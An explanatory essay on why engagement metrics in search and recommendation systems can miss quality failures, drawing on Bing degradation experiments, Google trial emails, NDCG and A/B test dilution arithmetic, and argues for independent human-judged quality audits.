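# Why engagement metrics miss serious failures in search and recommendation, and how independent quality audits find them

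## What engagement metrics measure and what a quality audit adds

A ranked system is a search engine, recommender or feed that chooses items and puts them in order, such as Google Search, Amazon's product listings, Netflix's film suggestions or TikTok's main feed. The companies that run these systems judge them mostly by engagement metrics, which are computed from user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. In a quality audit, judges grade a planned sample of results against a stated standard, without relying on engagement.

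Engagement can rise when quality falls. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor results, and queries per user rose by more than 10%. Whether such a rise is good depends on what the metric measures, and working that out takes some knowledge of how the system produces a list of results and what the company records.

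### How a ranked system builds a list

The system first retrieves a set of candidates from everything it could show. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines candidates as items plausibly of interest to a particular user in a particular context. A model then scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. A search engine chooses candidates largely by the query. A feed has no query, so its operator has far more freedom over what goes into it.

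Most large feeds sort mainly by predicted engagement. The social network X (formerly Twitter) published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X says the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from everywhere else, uses a model to estimate the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post, and scores the post by a weighted combination of those probabilities. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post with a 15% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17, so it ranks lower.

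Full ranking formulas often have hundreds of additional terms and adjustments, including scores for item quality, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and research institutions. Predicted engagement is still the core, for a practical reason that Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but an algorithm can't work out from those goals alone which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement to choose, because people either react or don't react to each post they are shown. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal.

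### What the logs hold and what each metric stands for

The logs are detailed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), ruling on remedies in the antitrust case against Google, described one Google dataset as essentially a "super query log". For each search, it holds the query's text and language, the user's location and device type, the results and other features on the page, and the user's actions there, including clicks, hovers and time spent. Google also records whether and how quickly people click back from a web page.

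A company computes its metrics from logs like these. Click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it appeared. It is a proxy for relevance or interest, though strictly for how relevant the item looked, since people click before they read. Dwell time is how long people stay after clicking, and it is a proxy for whether the page was useful. *What Matters in a Measure* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) cites some support for these interpretations from work that paired search logs with recordings of searchers' faces. Clicks with a long dwell time went with expressions of happiness, and queries that people went on to rephrase went with anger.

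Watch time is the equivalent for video, a proxy for how much the viewer liked the video. Narayanan recounts that YouTube ranked by click-through rate until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short run and retention rose in the long run.

Queries per user is the awkward one. A search company likes it because it feeds market share, and share of all queries was one of Bing's two top-level goals. Kohavi and colleagues break a month's distinct queries into three factors:

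queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here begins with a query and ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. Sessions per user is a proxy for satisfaction, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session is a proxy for effort. A drop in it is good if people are finding what they came for, but it also drops when they give up. Queries per user, the product of these two metrics, can therefore rise because people are more satisfied or because they have to search harder, and the total alone doesn't show which.

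Retention measures whether people choose to keep using the service, for instance through counts of daily or monthly active users. Of all these metrics, it is closest to what the business wants, but it changes slowly, so teams rely on quicker metrics that can mislead them. Thomas and colleagues report that Netflix once trained its recommender to predict clicks. The model predicted clicks well, but subscriber retention did not improve to match. A team can also discard a real improvement because the quicker metric didn't change.

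### How an A/B test turns logs into a decision

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. To test a new ranking model, for example, a search team keeps half its users on the old ranking (the control) and gives the other half the new one (the treatment). Each user stays in the same group from visit to visit, and the software logs what they do. After a week or two, the usual length of a launch test according to Cunningham and colleagues, an analyst averages each metric over the users in each group and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Because random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, a difference that passes the test very probably comes from the ranking.

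A tested change will raise some metrics and lower others, so someone has to decide in advance which ones count. The overall evaluation criterion is the metric or combination of metrics used to decide whether the change ships. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on such experiments, that the company must be able to measure this criterion within the test and must have grounds to believe that it drives long-term goals. Bing's criterion weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

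In their main example, a Bing employee proposed longer ad headlines in 2012. The idea sat in the backlog for over six months until a developer tested it on some users. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, with no significant damage to the key user-experience metrics. Nobody had guessed it was worth so much. A/B tests are valuable because they measure effects that experts are bad at predicting, and they do so at a scale no panel of judges could match (Bing runs over 10,000 a year).

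An A/B test does not require anyone to read the search results. Some companies add a quality score to the metrics that decide a launch. Without one, the test compares only how two groups of users behave, and the decision is only as good as the link between behaviour and quality. Part of that link is assumed. The test's design fixes the number of users in each group, so it cannot measure whether a better search engine attracts new users. Kohavi and colleagues state that they assume a better experience will attract them later.

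### Who gives the signal, how and when

Clicks and judges' grades are two of several kinds of evidence about search performance. Thomas and colleagues classify these signals by whether they are implicit (inferred from behaviour) or explicit (statements about how the system did), whether they come from the searcher or a third party, and whether they arrive during use or afterwards.

| Signal | Source | During use | Afterwards |
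|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Searcher | Clicks, dwell time | What the searcher does with the result |
| Implicit | Third party | (no example) | How long a judge takes to decide |
| Explicit | Searcher | Feedback buttons | Questionnaires |
| Explicit | Third party | Think-aloud studies in a laboratory | Judges' grades of results |

Most of these are expensive or sparse, and hard to reuse. Two are very common: clicks and similar behaviour during the search, and third-party grades given afterwards. They differ on all three characteristics, which makes them useful together, because a mistake in inferring opinions from behaviour has no obvious way to affect a judge's grade. The judge's weakness is not being the person who wanted something. Surveys fall in between, since the user answers explicitly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas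 a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement.

### Relevance labels and NDCG

A relevance label is a judge's grade of how well a result fits a query or a recommendation's purpose. Ideally the searcher would supply the label, but Thomas and Craswell (2023) note in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that this is hard to arrange at scale, so third-party labellers usually do it instead.

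Scoring a whole list requires combining its labels into one number. The most common method is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002). Their paper, *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, starts from the observations that highly relevant documents are more useful than marginal ones, and that a document is less useful the further down the list it sits, because fewer people get that far. The version that Sakai's *Metrics, Statistics, Tests* describes as probably the most widely used converts each label into a gain and divides the gain at rank r by log₂(r + 1). The divisors for the top three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2. Dividing the sum of these discounted gains by the same sum for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

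For example, a search for how to renew a passport might return three pages: the official renewal page (gain 3), a newspaper article that mentions renewals (gain 1) and a hotel's home page (gain 0). This example assumes no other relevant page exists.

| Order of gains | Discounted sum | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.63 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 0 (top two swapped) | 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 2.89 | 0.80 |
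| 3, 0, 1 (bottom two swapped) | 3/1 + 0/1.585 + 1/2 = 3.50 | 0.96 |

Putting the newspaper above the passport office costs a fifth of the score. Putting the hotel above the newspaper costs very little.

The score depends on the details of the formula. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original discount divides by log₂ r from the second rank on. Since log₂ 2 is 1, ranks 1 and 2 both count in full, and swapping the top two pages doesn't change the score. The ideal order includes every relevant page in the collection, even those the engine missed. If the collection had a second page with gain 3 that the engine missed, the first list in the table would score 0.67.

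NDCG also doesn't measure anything the labels leave out. TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for retrieval research, has historically rewarded systems for returning documents on the right topic and ignored whether they were credible. Thomas and colleagues report that this led to better models of topic and little work on credibility. A fraudulent passport service that matches the query earns a high grade under such a scheme, so judges need a standard that mentions fraud in order to catch it.

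### What makes an audit independent

A quality audit needs a sample of results as users would see them, a written standard, judges to apply it, and a way to turn their grades into a number with a margin of error. Thomas and colleagues compare metrics of this kind to a chef who inspects each plate before it leaves the kitchen. A careful chef also checks things a diner would never notice, such as whether the kitchen is clean.

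An audit also needs independence, and people use that word for at least three different things.

An audit is independent of the signal when its grades do not derive from whatever the ranker optimises. Scoring posts by their clicks, for example, would not be an independent audit of a feed trained on clicks. Independence is also easy to lose when a ranker trains on human ratings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google trains its RankEmbed ranking models on search logs and scores from human raters, and that it uses such scores to measure the quality of its results. An audit that reused the scores from the training set would partly be testing the model on data it had already learned from. Using new queries helps, as does grading results on something the ranker has not been trained on.

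An audit is independent of the team when the people who built a change do not choose the sample, write the standard or grade the results. Moehring and colleagues note that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. A team whose launch depends on the result tends to find reasons why the bad examples are unrepresentative, even if it is not being dishonest.

An audit is independent of the company if an outside body runs it and can publish the findings. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms withhold design changes from a group of users for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit the experiment to an independent third party. This would check whether the company ran and reported the experiment properly, but it would be a quality audit in the sense used here only if someone also judged what the users saw.

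An internal audit can be independent of both the engagement signal and the ranking team. A measurement group with its own budget and reporting line can draw the sample, write the guidelines and hire the judges without involving the ranking engineers. Such an audit cannot offer assurance to outsiders, because the company still decides what to investigate and what to release.

### Failures that matter more than their clicks

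Any defect in a ranked system has a prevalence, which is the share of views, results or queries that have the defect, and a severity, which is how badly it hurts a person it reaches. Multiplying the two gives a rough total of harm, but that total is a poor way to define what to look for, because enough slightly boring pages will outweigh a few people losing their savings. A high-impact failure is one that seriously harms the people it reaches, however few they are. Low prevalence makes such a failure harder to find but does not reduce the harm to each person affected.

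Click metrics partly reflect how common a bad result is, but not how much harm it does. For example, two bad results, a dull article and a fake bank helpline, might each appear 1,000 times among ten million result views and get 300 clicks. Both would have a click-through rate of 30% and add 300 clicks to the total. But the article might waste a minute of each reader's time, or five hours in total, while the helpline takes £1,000 from one visitor in thirty, or £10,000 from ten people. Replacing either one with an honest page that also draws 300 clicks would leave the metric unchanged. A judge who checks the phone number against the bank's own website can give the helpline the worst grade on the scale, and the grading standard can weight that grade in proportion to the harm.

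## How worse results can raise engagement

The Bing bug that raised queries per user by more than 10% also raised revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's two top-level goals were its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so a team that took them literally would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues point out the absurd implication that Bing should degrade its results on purpose to get these short-term gains.

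The extra queries came from people who didn't find what they wanted and searched again. The extra money came from ads, which drew more clicks because the unpaid results had got worse, making the ads relatively more relevant. The additional searches explain only part of the gain, since each query also earned roughly 18% more than before (1.30 ÷ 1.10 = 1.18). Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes in more money for a while and then loses customers. They don't report what the bug was, how long it ran or whether these users later came back less often, so they haven't shown that this bug drove users away.

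### Visits and effort

Their remedy starts from the breakdown of monthly queries into users, sessions per user and queries per session. Since a test's design fixes the number of users, only the last two can move, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a bad ranking change makes the average user visit slightly less often but search more on each visit:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
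|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| After | 3.9 | 2.3 | 8.97 |
| Change | −2.5% | +15% | +12% |

Queries rise by 12% while sessions fall by 2.5%. The extra searching in each session could hide a much larger loss. At 2.3 queries per session, queries per user would not drop below the original 8.0 until sessions per user had fallen by 13%, to 3.48.

Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the key metric to increase, and warn against using distinct queries alone to decide what to launch. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, since one task can take several queries, but they had no good way to identify tasks.

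Managers at Google argued over the same problem in 2019. Its advertising managers declared an internal emergency that February because search revenue was behind plan, and one reason they gave was slow growth in queries. Ben Gomes, then head of search, thought the number of queries was a poor measure of growth because some changes that help users also reduce queries. Shashi Thakur, who led much of the search engineering, had told Gomes in an email thread that month that more efficient searches could reduce queries in the short term and bring more use later (Gomes, 2019, *Re: Getting ridiculous*).

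The emails came out at Google's antitrust trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes drafted a message in March 2019 saying that Google could raise the number of queries "quite easily in the short term in user-negative ways". The draft's examples, quoted in The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), included turning off spelling correction and ranking improvements. Gomes testified that Google would never have done such things and that he didn't believe he had sent the message.

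In the draft, Gomes also thought that using queries as a launch metric would have a "subtly bad effect" even if the company refused to do anything obviously bad. A team can run hundreds of honest experiments, ship the changes that raise queries, and unintentionally select ones that make people work harder.

Google settled on a count of "semantic user needs", which groups similar queries within a visit. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries for one need. This is close to the count of tasks that Kohavi and colleagues wanted. The emails and testimony are evidence of what Google's search managers believed about queries, but they don't include any measurement of what happens when results get worse.

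### The 2011 degradation experiment

Song, Shi and Fu (2013) made that measurement in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days between January and March 2011, they deliberately showed worse rankings to a random group of users on a commercial search engine. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a workshop of experimenters from 15 platforms and four universities, identifies the engine as Bing.

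The experiment enrolled 2.2 million users in the United States, about half of whom kept the normal ranking. The rest got an old ranker with a simpler machine-learning model and different features. Its NDCG was about 3 points lower, or 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The top ten results differed for almost every query, but many queries kept the same top three or five, and people seldom look further down. In one of the bad cases, a search for "yahoo email", the control group got the right page first, while the treatment group got Yahoo's home page, followed by an eHow article and a Wikipedia entry.

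The researchers expected sessions per user to drop within days. Counted cumulatively from the start of the test, the metric rose for the first three days and then gradually declined, and the decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Unique queries per session were already higher on the first day, averaging 3.66 in the treatment group and 3.57 in the control group, and they stayed about 1% higher for two weeks. In one pair of sessions, a control user searched for "free credit report" and clicked a Federal Trade Commission page. A treatment user who started with the same words needed three queries to reach it.

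The experiment gives good evidence that worse ranking made people search more on each visit, but weak evidence that it ever made them visit more. From the first day, the rise in queries per session was far larger than chance would readily produce, whereas the early rise in sessions was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that engagement rose significantly in the short term, which fits the queries better than the visits. Kohavi and colleagues show how easily early results mislead. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's difference has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for a 21-day test.

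Over the whole experiment, the worse ranking made people use the engine slightly less often. People in the treatment group searched on an average of 4.500 days and people in the control group on 4.515, a difference of about a third of one percent (p = 0.004, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a thousand). The time between a user's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups, so the worse ranking did not noticeably increase the number of people who left altogether.

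### The users who met the worst results

Most people in the treatment group saw few very bad results and did not change their habits, which diluted the average effect. To find the people who had seen such results, the researchers asked human assessors to grade the top ten results for queries that both groups had issued. They kept about 450 queries for which the old ranker's NDCG over the top three results was at least 0.6 lower than that of the control group's ranker. They then selected the users who first issued one of these queries after the third week. There were 5,134 in the treatment group and 5,287 in the control group, which got the better results.

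The two groups of users behaved alike for three weeks. Within a few days of first seeing the bad results, treatment users averaged about 5% fewer sessions than control users, and the gap peaked at 20%.

The 20% figure is less certain than the small average loss. Random assignment made the two full groups comparable, but the researchers selected these users by what they searched for after the groups had spent three weeks on different rankers. If the worse ranking had already changed who was still searching, or what they searched for, the subsets could differ for other reasons. The subsets had behaved similarly beforehand, which makes this less likely. A second check gave mixed results. Treatment users who had issued more than two of the bad queries clicked less and asked easier questions than those who had issued one or two, but their sessions per user were not significantly lower (2.81 against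 2.84).

These users also changed what they searched for. For about a week they issued more queries, and longer ones, as they tried to get the engine to work. Then they issued fewer and shorter ones. Navigational queries, in which someone wants a particular site such as Facebook, rose from around 40% of their searches to as much as 64% on day 40. (The researchers counted a query as navigational if more than 80% of all clicks on it went to the top three addresses.)

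This shift explains how click-through rate could recover while the ranking stayed bad. Even a poor ranker can usually find Facebook, and people who search for Facebook usually click. As easy queries replaced hard ones, the treatment users' click-through rate returned to roughly the control users' level. An analyst who looked only at that metric near the end of the experiment would have seen little wrong. Song and colleagues believe these users had lost trust in the engine, and the logs are consistent with that. But one engine's logs can't show whether people took their harder questions to a competitor or stopped asking them.

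The paper is inconsistent about how click-through rate changed after people saw the bad results. According to the text, it dropped substantially in the first week and then recovered, but according to the chart's caption, it rose first and then suddenly dropped. The average was 0.844 before exposure and 0.836 after, a modest fall that doesn't settle which account is right. The claim that click-through rate recovered depends on the text being right, but the inconsistency doesn't affect the finding that people shifted to easier queries.

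### A metric that fell at once

Some engagement metrics did reflect the damage. Song and colleagues also tracked the query success rate, the share of queries where the person clicks a result and stays on it for more than 30 seconds. It fell as soon as the ranking got worse and remained roughly 2% to 3.5% below the control group's. The time between queries also shortened, as people gave up on a page of results and tried again.

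These figures come from the same kind of logs as queries per user, so the experiment supports only a narrow claim, that a metric is misleading when it rises both for people who are finding things and for people who are still looking. It doesn't show that behaviour contains no sign of a quality loss. Counting 30-second visits separates some successes from some failures, but it can't distinguish a helpful page from a plausible but wrong one that takes just as long to read.

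The query success rate has also become less reliable, because it treats every search without a click as a failure and search engines now answer many questions on the results page. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges at Microsoft to review whole search sessions, including video recordings. The judges considered 53% of the searches without a click successful, and 6.5% of the searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample contains more difficult sessions than usual, so these are not rates for all searches, but they still show that counting clicks would misclassify many people's searches.

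### Sessions per user as a repair

Using sessions per user removes the reward for making people search again. Its main cost is low sensitivity. In an A/B test, the margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to

coefficient of variation ÷ √(number of users)

where the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. As a test runs, it takes in more users, which normally shrinks the margin. With sessions per user, however, the differences between frequent and occasional visitors grow faster than the average does. Kohavi and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving the ratio within 10% of its starting value over 31 days.

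Running the test longer therefore adds little precision, so a team that wants a smaller margin has to include more people each day. Halving the margin takes about four times as many users, who are then less available for other experiments. If the margin hardly shrank in the 2011 result, the fall in sessions probably became significant after two weeks because the loss itself had grown.

### Predicting failed sessions

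A more sensitive approach is to estimate from behaviour whether each session failed. Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues did this in *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*, a 2015 paper from the Russian search company Yandex, using switches to a competitor as the sign of failure. Yandex could see switches only for people who had installed its browser or toolbar, so the researchers trained a model to predict them from features such as the sequence of long clicks, short clicks and quick repeat queries. They used 224,000 sessions from those people, with half the users for training and half for testing, and then applied the model to everyone. Their metric, pSwitch, is the average predicted probability that a session contains a switch, so a higher value means a worse search engine.

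They tried it on eight changes that experts had already classed as better or worse. Sessions per user correctly detected two of them, and pSwitch detected five. Two of the changes were deliberate degradations of the ranking:

| Change | p-value, sessions per user | p-value, pSwitch |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking algorithm from a year earlier | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| Two random results between positions 2 and 9 swapped | 0.28 | 0.0016 |

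A team relying on sessions per user would have found no significant effect in either test at the usual threshold of 0.05. The plain share of searches without a click also detected both effects, but it wrongly indicated that one of the ranking improvements had made results worse.

A predictive model can fail when the page changes. A version of pSwitch that also counted clicks on ads and on special blocks, such as image results, scored an improvement to those blocks as a deterioration. According to the researchers, a change in the page's design alters how often people can click on such items, whether or not they are satisfied. The version in the table ignores the type of result clicked. It made no wrong calls, although it did not detect a deliberate worsening of the special blocks.

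Song and colleagues had built a related model that predicts whether a given person will search less next week. For frequent users, it was right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Clicks, session length and searches without a click were much better predictors than the number of sessions in earlier weeks, which was almost useless. However, the model made predictions about individuals, and the researchers did not use it to decide any A/B tests.

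Hwang and colleagues update the idea with a metric called Session Success Rate. They train models to predict the judges' verdicts from signals such as scrolling, time on the results page and rephrased queries, then average the predictions for the queries in each session. Across about 4,000 experiments at Microsoft, this metric produced a statistically significant result about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. In one test of a new ranking model, click metrics improved but successful searches without a click declined, so the team investigated instead of shipping the model.

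A metric can produce more significant results without being correct more often, and there is less evidence on correctness. Hwang and colleagues compared the new metric with sessions per user in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The two metrics agreed in seven experiments and moved in opposite directions in one, and in the other four the new metric showed no significant change. This comparison treats sessions per user as correct, even though the new metric is meant to improve on it. Measured against the judges' verdicts on whole sessions, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68, while always giving the same answer would score 0.50. Microsoft uses the new metric alongside older ones and relies on the older ones when a redesign interferes with the signals the new one needs. Each new interface also requires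 more checking by human judges, and this extra labelling offsets part of the saving in test traffic.

### Running tests for longer

Song and colleagues advise running a ranking test until its trend is clear, which in their case took at least two weeks. Some effects take much longer to appear. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, demoting videos classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style" cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above that of a comparison group.

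Such reversals are rare overall. Sigerson and colleagues cite a set of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The 2011 experiment doesn't contradict them, since its early rise in sessions was never significant. But the workshop participants named changes to content quality and relevance as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and these are the changes a ranking team makes. Companies also tend to stop tests that look bad early, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones.

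A longer test delays a good change for half the users or exposes them to a bad one for longer. The harm can also outlast the test. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day experiment, perhaps the one already mentioned, after which differences in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. Three months after a bug that gave people a very bad experience, the affected groups had not fully recovered. If a company reuses those groups, the old damage distorts its next experiment.

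### How current the evidence is

The central experiment is nearly 16 years old and tested a results page made mostly of links. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment in 2025 or 2026 that deliberately worsened a major search engine's results. Sigerson and colleagues still use the 2011 experiment as their example from search.

Google has also run degradation experiments, which the public knows mainly through a dispute over what they mean. Open Markets Institute's *Google Quality Issues*, a comment from an anti-monopoly group, describes a loss of quality comparable to removing two Wikipedias from the index, with global search revenue falling by less than 1%. It concludes that Google has no real incentive to improve its results. Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who set up the experiments, objected in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. As far as Moulton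 knows, nobody removed Wikipedia, and the comparison conveyed the size of a change in scores based on human ratings. Moulton also considers the measured effects large and reports that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse.

Moulton works for Google and the Open Markets Institute campaigns against it, and neither gives the length of the tests or the number of users. The direction of the revenue changes is still informative. Google's revenue reportedly fell when its results got worse, while Bing's rose by 30% during the bug, so worse results don't always raise revenue, even before long-term losses are counted.

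Companies still report ambiguous metrics as gains. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), which describes an AI search system at the Chinese company Baidu, counts as an improvement a 1.45% fall in the "change query rate", apparently the rate at which people rephrase a search. That agrees with the 2011 evidence, in which repeated searching was a sign of trouble. *WeSearch* (2026) reports a one-month test of a new retrieval system for search in the messaging app WeChat. Time spent on the results page rose by 0.71%, which the paper interprets as greater engagement with the results. That may be right, since clicks on articles rose by 2.27% per user. But people also spend longer on a results page when they can't find what they want, and none of the reported metrics distinguishes between these two explanations.

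## How averages hide severe failures in small slices

Even a metric that falls when results get worse can miss a serious failure that few people encounter. A/B tests and dashboards mostly report averages over all traffic, so the unaffected traffic dilutes any change in a small slice. A slice is a defined part of the traffic, such as one language, product category or group of users.

### The arithmetic of dilution

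Let p be a slice's share of all queries, and suppose the success rate inside the slice drops by d while nothing changes elsewhere. The overall success rate is p × (rate in the slice) + (1 − p) × (rate elsewhere). Only the first term changes, so the overall success rate falls by p × d.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of queries an A/B test needs in each arm (the treatment group or the control group) to detect that fall:

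n = 16s² ÷ (pd)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the metric from one query to the next. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, rounded up, for a significance threshold of 5% and a power of 80% (an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size). Since p is squared, a slice one-tenth the size needs a test 100 times as large.

Suppose that 70% of searches succeed, and a bad ranking change halves that rate to 35% on 0.2% of queries, perhaps those in one minority language. The average falls by 0.002 × 35 = 0.07 points, from 70% to 69.93%. The variance, s², of a yes-or-no metric with a 70% success rate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so to detect the drop the test needs 16 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0007², or about 6.9 million queries per arm. A test that compared only queries inside the slice would need 16 × 0.21 ÷ 0.35², or about 30 per arm.

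Collecting those 30 still takes some traffic, because only one query in 500 belongs to the slice. The last column of this table counts all the queries that must pass through each arm to supply enough from the slice:

| Slice's share of queries | Fall in the average | Queries per arm, testing the average | Queries per arm, testing the slice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 points | 2,700 | 270 |
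| 1% | 0.35 points | 270,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.07 points | 6.9 million | 14,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.007 points | 690 million | 140,000 |

Testing the slice alone reduces the traffic needed by a factor of 1/p, which is 500 in the example. All these figures are correct only if queries are independent. In practice, a test assigns users to each version, and one person's queries tend to succeed or fail together, so the test needs more traffic than calculated here.

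Multiplying p by d can also give the wrong answer when a metric averages over each user's sessions before averaging over users. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) gives an example with two people. A feature saves the first person 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions, and the second person 20 milliseconds in one of ten. Their average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the metric improves by 26 milliseconds. But the mean saving in affected sessions is 60 milliseconds and the mean share of affected sessions is 30%, which multiply to only 18 milliseconds. Multiplying the averages works only when the size of the effect is uncorrelated with the share of a person's sessions that are affected.

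### What a neutral result leaves open

Rearranged, the same rule gives a test's minimum detectable effect, the smallest change it can reliably detect, as 4s ÷ √n. With one million queries per arm and a 70% success rate, the minimum is 0.18 percentage points. Such a test would detect the halved success rate only about one time in five. Even if every search in the slice failed, the average would fall by 0.14 percentage points, still below the minimum.

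Real tests can be much less sensitive than this. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN.com in which page views per user rose by 0.5%. The business would care about a change of that size, but it was not statistically significant. The test had only enough users to detect changes of 7.8% or more with 80% power, so the lack of a significant result was not evidence that page views had stayed the same.

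A very large platform can easily collect the 6.9 million queries needed in each arm. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, so both arms together would take roughly 0.1% of one day's traffic. A shop with 100,000 searches a day would need four and a half months.

A larger test doesn't help when the same change improves results elsewhere. If the new ranking raises success by 0.1 points on the other 99.8% of queries, the overall rate goes up by 0.03 points. A big enough test would detect that gain, and the team would ship the change with the failure in it. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a milder case from Bing, where a new ad algorithm was supposed to raise revenue without showing more ads. Revenue rose by 2.3% and ads per page fell by 0.6%. But the fall came from pages people reloaded with the back button. On pages they saw for the first time, the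 number of ads rose by 0.3%, and the team concluded that the algorithm had missed its goal.

A company's size doesn't make the drop visible on a dashboard either, because a dashboard usually follows one system over time, and the difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday doesn't shrink as more people search. Google's *Introducing weekly and monthly views in Search Console* (2025) mentions that misaligned weekends make daily charts hard to interpret when site owners compare two periods. If a success rate normally moves by half a point over a week (an invented figure), a drop of 0.07 points is about a seventh of the usual swing.

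*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) advises running control and treatment at the same time to remove the weekly cycle from the comparison. But this only works for changes that only one group gets. An error in data that both versions use harms both groups alike, so the test shows no difference.

### Two defects at Target

The US retailer Target has published two relevant cases. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model to grade samples of Target's recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert when a grade is low.

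In one group of related-item recommendations, the alerts clustered in a few categories, among long-tail items (products that each draw little traffic). The team traced them to a statistical error in a collaborative-filtering step, which recommends products based on patterns in what shoppers view or buy. Nesen and colleagues write that click or conversion metrics "could easily dilute the signal" because these items made up a small share of traffic.

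The formula makes that plausible, but it is still an inference. Nesen and colleagues don't show the click metrics or report the slice's share of traffic or how far its clicks fell, if at all. Without p and d, we can't calculate whether an A/B test or dashboard of ordinary size would have missed the defect.

The other defect affected bundles, which are sets of products that people might buy together. The system filled some of the places in bundles from a backup source. For a children's board book, the backup items included an adult horror paperback, an adult romance and a teen fantasy novel. The language model scored these 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while items from the book's own franchise scored 9 and 10. Target developed new bundling algorithms in response to the alerts.

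Nesen and colleagues then compared the old and new algorithms offline on the same 99 products. The alert rate, the share of recommended pairs with a grade of 3 or lower, was 41.6% with the old algorithms and 9.8% with the new ones, and the margins of error are far from overlapping. But the new algorithms recommended fewer items, about 3.5 per product instead of 10, and the number of pairs without an alert fell from about 580 to 310. Most shoppers would probably prefer the shorter list to one that includes horror novels, but confirming that would require a live experiment, which Nesen and colleagues leave to future work.

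This defect is a weaker example of dilution. Two in five pairs failed, so a click rate for that placement alone might have revealed the problem. Nesen and colleagues conclude that aggregate behavioural metrics would probably have missed both defects, but they show no engagement data for either.

### Measuring only the people affected

A defender of engagement metrics can reply that the averaging is at fault, and that clicks would reveal the failure if analysts looked at the right users. Triggered analysis does this for A/B tests by comparing only users whom a change could have affected. For example, if a team alters a checkout page that 10% of visitors reach, it leaves out the other 90%. Deng and Hu, who worked at Microsoft, report that some search features affect less than 0.1% of traffic. Their team required a triggered analysis for any feature that reached less than 20%.

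Measuring only the customers who saw a change can reveal an effect that the overall average hides. Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* describes the online furniture shop's test of AI-written review summaries. Across about 4.2 million customers per arm, the add-to-cart rate changed by −0.01%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the summary was so far down the page that only 34% of customers scrolled to it. Among those 1.4 million per arm, the rate rose by 0.20%, a statistically significant gain. Dilution alone would produce an overall rise of 0.34 × 0.20% = 0.07%, which Wayfair calls close enough to the measured figure, though it gives no margin of error. A harmful effect of the same size among those customers would have looked just as neutral in the overall results.

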